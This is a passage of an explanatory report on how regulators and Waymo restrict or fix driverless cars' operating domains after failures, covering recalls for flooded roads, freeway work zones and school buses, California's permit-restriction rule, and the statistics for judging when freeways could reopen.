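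China voted for the global regulation and is writing a national one based on the same draft. Its representative told the UN negotiators in January 2026 that the national version has additional and more detailed provisions. That could make approval more predictable than under the UN text, but less flexible for a company whose system doesn't fit the details.

Florida regulates much more lightly. Under a 2019 law, a company can run driverless vehicles there without state approval of the ODD. The vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its ADS fails, and local governments may not add requirements. The company therefore decides when to add a city, a road type or a kind of weather. This has probably helped Tesla and Waymo open there quickly, but it also means that the first outside review of a new condition may come after a crash.

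Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026 to replace these differing state rules with a clearer federal framework, according to Sidley. The firm considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its own regulations, but expects the text to influence what American regulators regard as good evidence. NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and traffic laws that differ between jurisdictions, and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

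## How a domain is reduced after failures

When a company finds a dangerous weakness in its cars, it can fix the software or keep the cars out of the conditions where the weakness appears. In the earlier formula for a fleet's overall crash rate, a fix lowers the crash rate in those conditions, while a restriction cuts their share of miles to zero. A restriction can take effect within hours, but a fix may take weeks to develop and test.

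Waymo has used both methods and describes them in its recall reports. In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA that a product has a safety defect, with a plan to remedy it. Waymo owns all the affected cars and applies the remedies itself.

| Recall | Problem | Systems | First response | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, December 2025 | Cars drove on while a school bus was still stopped | 3,067 | Software | 5 to 17 November 2025 |
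| 26E026, May 2026 | Cars slowed but did not stop for flood water | 3,791 | Restriction | Still in development in May 2026 |
| 26E035, June 2026 | Cars entered freeway work zones | 3,871 | Restriction | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| 26E086, November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Restriction | None by 30 November 2026 |
| Companion recall, November 2026 | Cars did not always stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand | 4,488 | Software | Completed 6 November 2026 |

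### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. TTNews places the event in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed on 6 May, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed and kept going.

The software detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly. Waymo says the defect affects only "higher speed roadways", perhaps because a car has to decide earlier there. By the stopping formula, a car on a wet road needs 49 metres to stop from 40 mph, compared with 21 metres from 25 mph.

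Waymo reduced its scope of operation the same day, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more of the times and places where its cars were likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. All 3,791 systems had the restriction four days before the company's Safety Board decided on a recall.

A restriction based on weather also excludes a lot of safe driving. If a road floods in one heavy storm out of 50, a company that closes it to its cars in every heavy storm gives up 49 storms in which they could have used it. The restriction doesn't change the software, so a car that met water from a burst main on a dry day might still slow down and drive into it.

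The April restriction didn't end the problem. In May, Waymo suspended all service in several cities, including Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). Suspending all service is a cruder restriction, but it doesn't require Waymo to predict which streets will flood.

Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall. NHTSA replied that the company had not supplied one and would have to describe it in an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have filed that report by early December. It may have improved the software since, but after seven months the public record shows only the temporary remedy.

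### Freeway work zones in spring

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned freeway roadworks, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that separated a closed lane from an open one. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that the trouble began as the car approached a merge. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post in which Slade described hearing sirens as the car drove through cones and feeling "utterly helpless".

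Waymo gave two causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the work zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. For example, if a lorry moves towards the car, the software may steer into an empty lane behind a row of cones to avoid it. Better cone recognition alone would not fix this, because the software also has to treat the closed lane as more dangerous than the alternative.

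The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, the day after the entries. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. Waymo submitted the first version of the report to NHTSA on 17 June and described the remedy in it only in general terms, so the restriction was the main protection for about a month.

The new software recognises freeway work zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and allow more remote assistance when a car enters one. It installed the software between 16 and 29 June.

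Waymo reported that it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, but public riders waited longer. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, described the return on 29 July, and Barmann wrote the next day that Bay Area freeway trips would restart within days. Waymo may have driven freeways without public riders in the intervening weeks, as it does when it opens a new city.

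### The autumn entries and California's order

The problem recurred about two months after the service reopened to the public. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) also gives a total of 11.

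The California DMV singled out two incidents. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and these are presumably among the eight. On 6 November, police were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

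On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways", according to a spokesperson quoted in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). The department called the operations an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the department acted because cars kept entering active work zones despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps that followed the May entries. The order became public on 17 November.

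Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. It still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. The company filed both November recalls with NHTSA on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). On 30 November, Rivers reported that the freeway recall had no final remedy and the cars were still off freeways.

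Waymo seems to have acted more slowly in the autumn than in the spring. In May it restricted freeway driving within a day. Its autumn count of entries begins at the start of October, 41 days before the DMV's order, and public accounts mention no freeway restriction by the company in that period. Waymo may have taken smaller steps, such as avoiding known closures, but any such steps did not prevent the entries of 5 and 9 November.

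### Section 228.22 of California's rules

Section 228.22, part of the rules that California adopted in April 2026, lets the California DMV restrict a deployment permit when a problem does not justify suspending or revoking it. The department can use any of these measures, alone or together:

- reduce the number of cars operating each day in an area
- reduce the ODD, for example by area, road type or weather
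- reduce the hours of operation
- require a test driver or support staff in the vehicle

The department must normally give 30 days' written notice before restricting a permit, but it can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", the phrase it used about Waymo. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

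To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it addressed the deficiencies. Once the department is satisfied, it must lift the restriction. The section requires no minimum mileage, whereas a company that wants to add freeways to its permit for the first time must drive at least 25,000 test miles.

This flexibility is sensible because 25,000 ordinary freeway miles might include only a few closed lanes. The DMV can ask for evidence about closures specifically, and according to Potter it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. But section 228.22 does not require the department to publish the evidence or explain why it is satisfied. If freeways reopen to the cars, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the evidence was better than it was in June.

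The rules also require a company to send the DMV its defect report on the day it files the report with NHTSA, and they let the DMV immediately suspend a permit for vehicles under an open recall of their ADS. The November freeway recall covers 4,488 cars and has no final remedy, so the DMV could apparently stop those operating in California. It has let them continue on ordinary streets, which suggests that it considers the freeway restriction sufficient for now. This restraint probably also encourages prompt reporting, since a company that expected a full suspension might delay filing until it had a remedy.

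### Fixing the software without a restriction

Waymo did not reduce its domain when its cars began driving past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour, so a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive off before the bus had switched off its red lights or pulled in its stop arm.

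Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. On 30 October, its Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November. Meanwhile, the cars kept operating around school buses. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November, but no collisions.

School buses are harder to exclude from a domain than freeways, because they stop on ordinary streets all over a city. The simplest restriction would be to stop service during the hours when buses pick up and drop off children. If that were four hours each school day, a company would lose 20 of the 168 hours in a week, or about 12%, including part of the morning rush.

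That is a lot to give up for a fault that software can fix quickly, but it isn't clear that this update fixed it. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo had installed it. When a company relies on a software fix alone, its cars keep driving in the dangerous condition even if the fix doesn't work. A temporary stop during school hours in Austin, where the violations had drawn complaints, would have given Waymo time to check whether the update worked.

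The companion recall of November 2026 concerned intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision that happened after something temporarily blocked a Waymo car's view of the officer whose directions it was following. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, but it had no fix ready for them. Whether a company restricts a domain or fixes the software therefore depends on how soon a fix is available and how easily the company can avoid the condition, as well as on the harm so far.

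### Why closed lanes led to a ban on all freeways

Waymo's permitted ODD included freeways and did not exclude closed lanes, so its cars should have been able to handle lane closures on freeways. They could drive reliably on most freeways most of the time, but not where workers had closed part of the road.

Excluding closed lanes and keeping the rest of the domain works only with a complete list of closures that gives the right places and times. Waymo tried something close to this in both April and June, when it improved its advance information about planned closures. But a crew may start early or move its cones, and no schedule includes a police traffic break. A car has to recognise any closure that isn't on its map, something the cars had already failed to do.

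A ban on freeways is much easier to enforce because every entrance is mapped and fixed, but the company gives up far more driving than the fault affects. If one freeway trip in 200 meets a closed lane, the ban also stops the 199 that don't. Technopolis News notes that freeways had greatly shortened trips on the San Francisco Peninsula that could otherwise take an hour.

The ban may also increase crashes, because many of the same trips continue on surface streets. In the earlier example, a company's cars crash once per million miles on streets and 0.4 times per million miles on freeways. If 20% of its miles are on freeways, its overall rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. Moving all those miles to streets raises the rate to 1.0, an increase of 14%. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether its cars follow this pattern. The average also doesn't reflect who is at risk, since a car that enters a closed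 lane at speed could hit several unprotected workers.

A smaller restriction might be possible. If crews close lanes mostly at night, for example, the company could keep driving on freeways by day. Section 228.22 allows the DMV to limit hours instead of road types. Waymo's report on the spring entries gives their dates but not their times, so outsiders can't judge how many of them a night-time ban would have prevented.

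### Whether Waymo added freeways too early

On 12 November 2025, Waymo became the first robotaxi company in the US to offer riders freeway trips, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). The DMV issued its order one day short of a year later. This history can be read as evidence that restriction works or that Waymo expanded its domain before its cars were ready.

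#### The case that restriction worked

In April and May, Waymo found the problems itself and limited its cars within about a day. The November order removed one road type and left the rest of the service running, with more than half a million trips a week. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that the California incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The company has also called them "largely isolated incidents" and cites 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

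None of the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes injured anyone, but 11 is too few to show that the risk is low. If each entry has the same probability p of injuring someone, independently of the others, the chance of 11 entries without an injury is (1 − p)¹¹, which falls to 5% when p is about 24%. The autumn record is therefore compatible with a risk of injury of almost one in four per entry, although the true risk is probably much lower.

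Waymo's overall record comes mostly from surface streets, so it is good evidence for letting the cars keep driving there, which the DMV has allowed, but weak evidence for letting them return to freeways.

The entries were also clustered. Of the 13 that Waymo described in the spring, 12 happened on two days, and three of the autumn's 11 were at a single closure. Hundreds of cars with the same software can all misread the same row of cones, whereas human drivers make different mistakes from one another. The company can limit the damage by sending the rest of the fleet around a closure as soon as one car has entered it. Waymo may have started doing this, but three cars still entered the closure on Route 101.

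#### The case that the domain grew too soon

At the launch, a critic called the move "a tremendous risk" and accused Waymo of trying to grow as fast as it could, according to Briefly's *In U.S. first, pioneering Mountain View robotaxi company Waymo will take to* (2025), a summary of a Mercury News article. In a statement reproduced by Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo answered such concerns by saying it had driven "millions of miles" on freeways, with employees and guests on board, and had done comprehensive testing.

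Waymo's original launch was defensible given those miles. Employees had taken driverless freeway trips for almost two years before the public launch, and the first entry in the recall report came five months after it. Closed lanes are rare enough that a company could drive millions of miles with few mistakes and still see several mistakes a week once its service grew. Waymo could have tested many more staged closures, but the later failures don't prove that it ignored clear evidence of danger.

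The decision to return in the summer is harder to defend. By then, Waymo knew that its cars had trouble with closed lanes and had seen two kinds of entry in five weeks. It resumed some freeway operations nine days after it began installing the new software, though public riders had to wait another month. By the autumn, the cars were entering closed lanes again, and the DMV relied on these repeated entries when it imposed the November order. The restrictions protected people while they were in force, but Waymo lifted the May restriction without adequate evidence that its remedy worked.

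No test can reproduce every arrangement of cones, so the remaining faults can only be found on the road, as with most rare conditions. But this supports a smaller return than the one Waymo made. The company could have limited the return to a few freeways, or put specialists on board, until its cars had passed a large number of real closures.

#### What would justify reopening

A period without incidents after reopening would provide little evidence at first. The cars had 11 entries in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If entries happened independently at that rate, the chance of none in n days would be e^(−11n/40), which falls to 5% after about 11 days. Several cars can enter the same closure, so counting occasions is safer than counting entries. If the 11 entries came from five occasions, the chance would take about 24 days to fall to 5%. Even then, the company would have shown only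 that its cars had improved, not that they were safe enough.

Waymo needs most of its evidence before that point, and can collect it without running driverless cars. On a closed track, engineers can vary the spacing of the cones, the position of the signs and the movement of nearby vehicles. On real freeways, a specialist can take over as soon as the car steers towards a closed lane, and the engineers can count that as an entry. Suppose the cars pass 3,000 different closures without an entry. By the rule of three, the chance of an entry would be below about 0.1% per closure, provided the closures resemble those the public service would meet. The DMV could then allow driverless trips on one freeway, or only by day, before it lifts the rest of the restriction.
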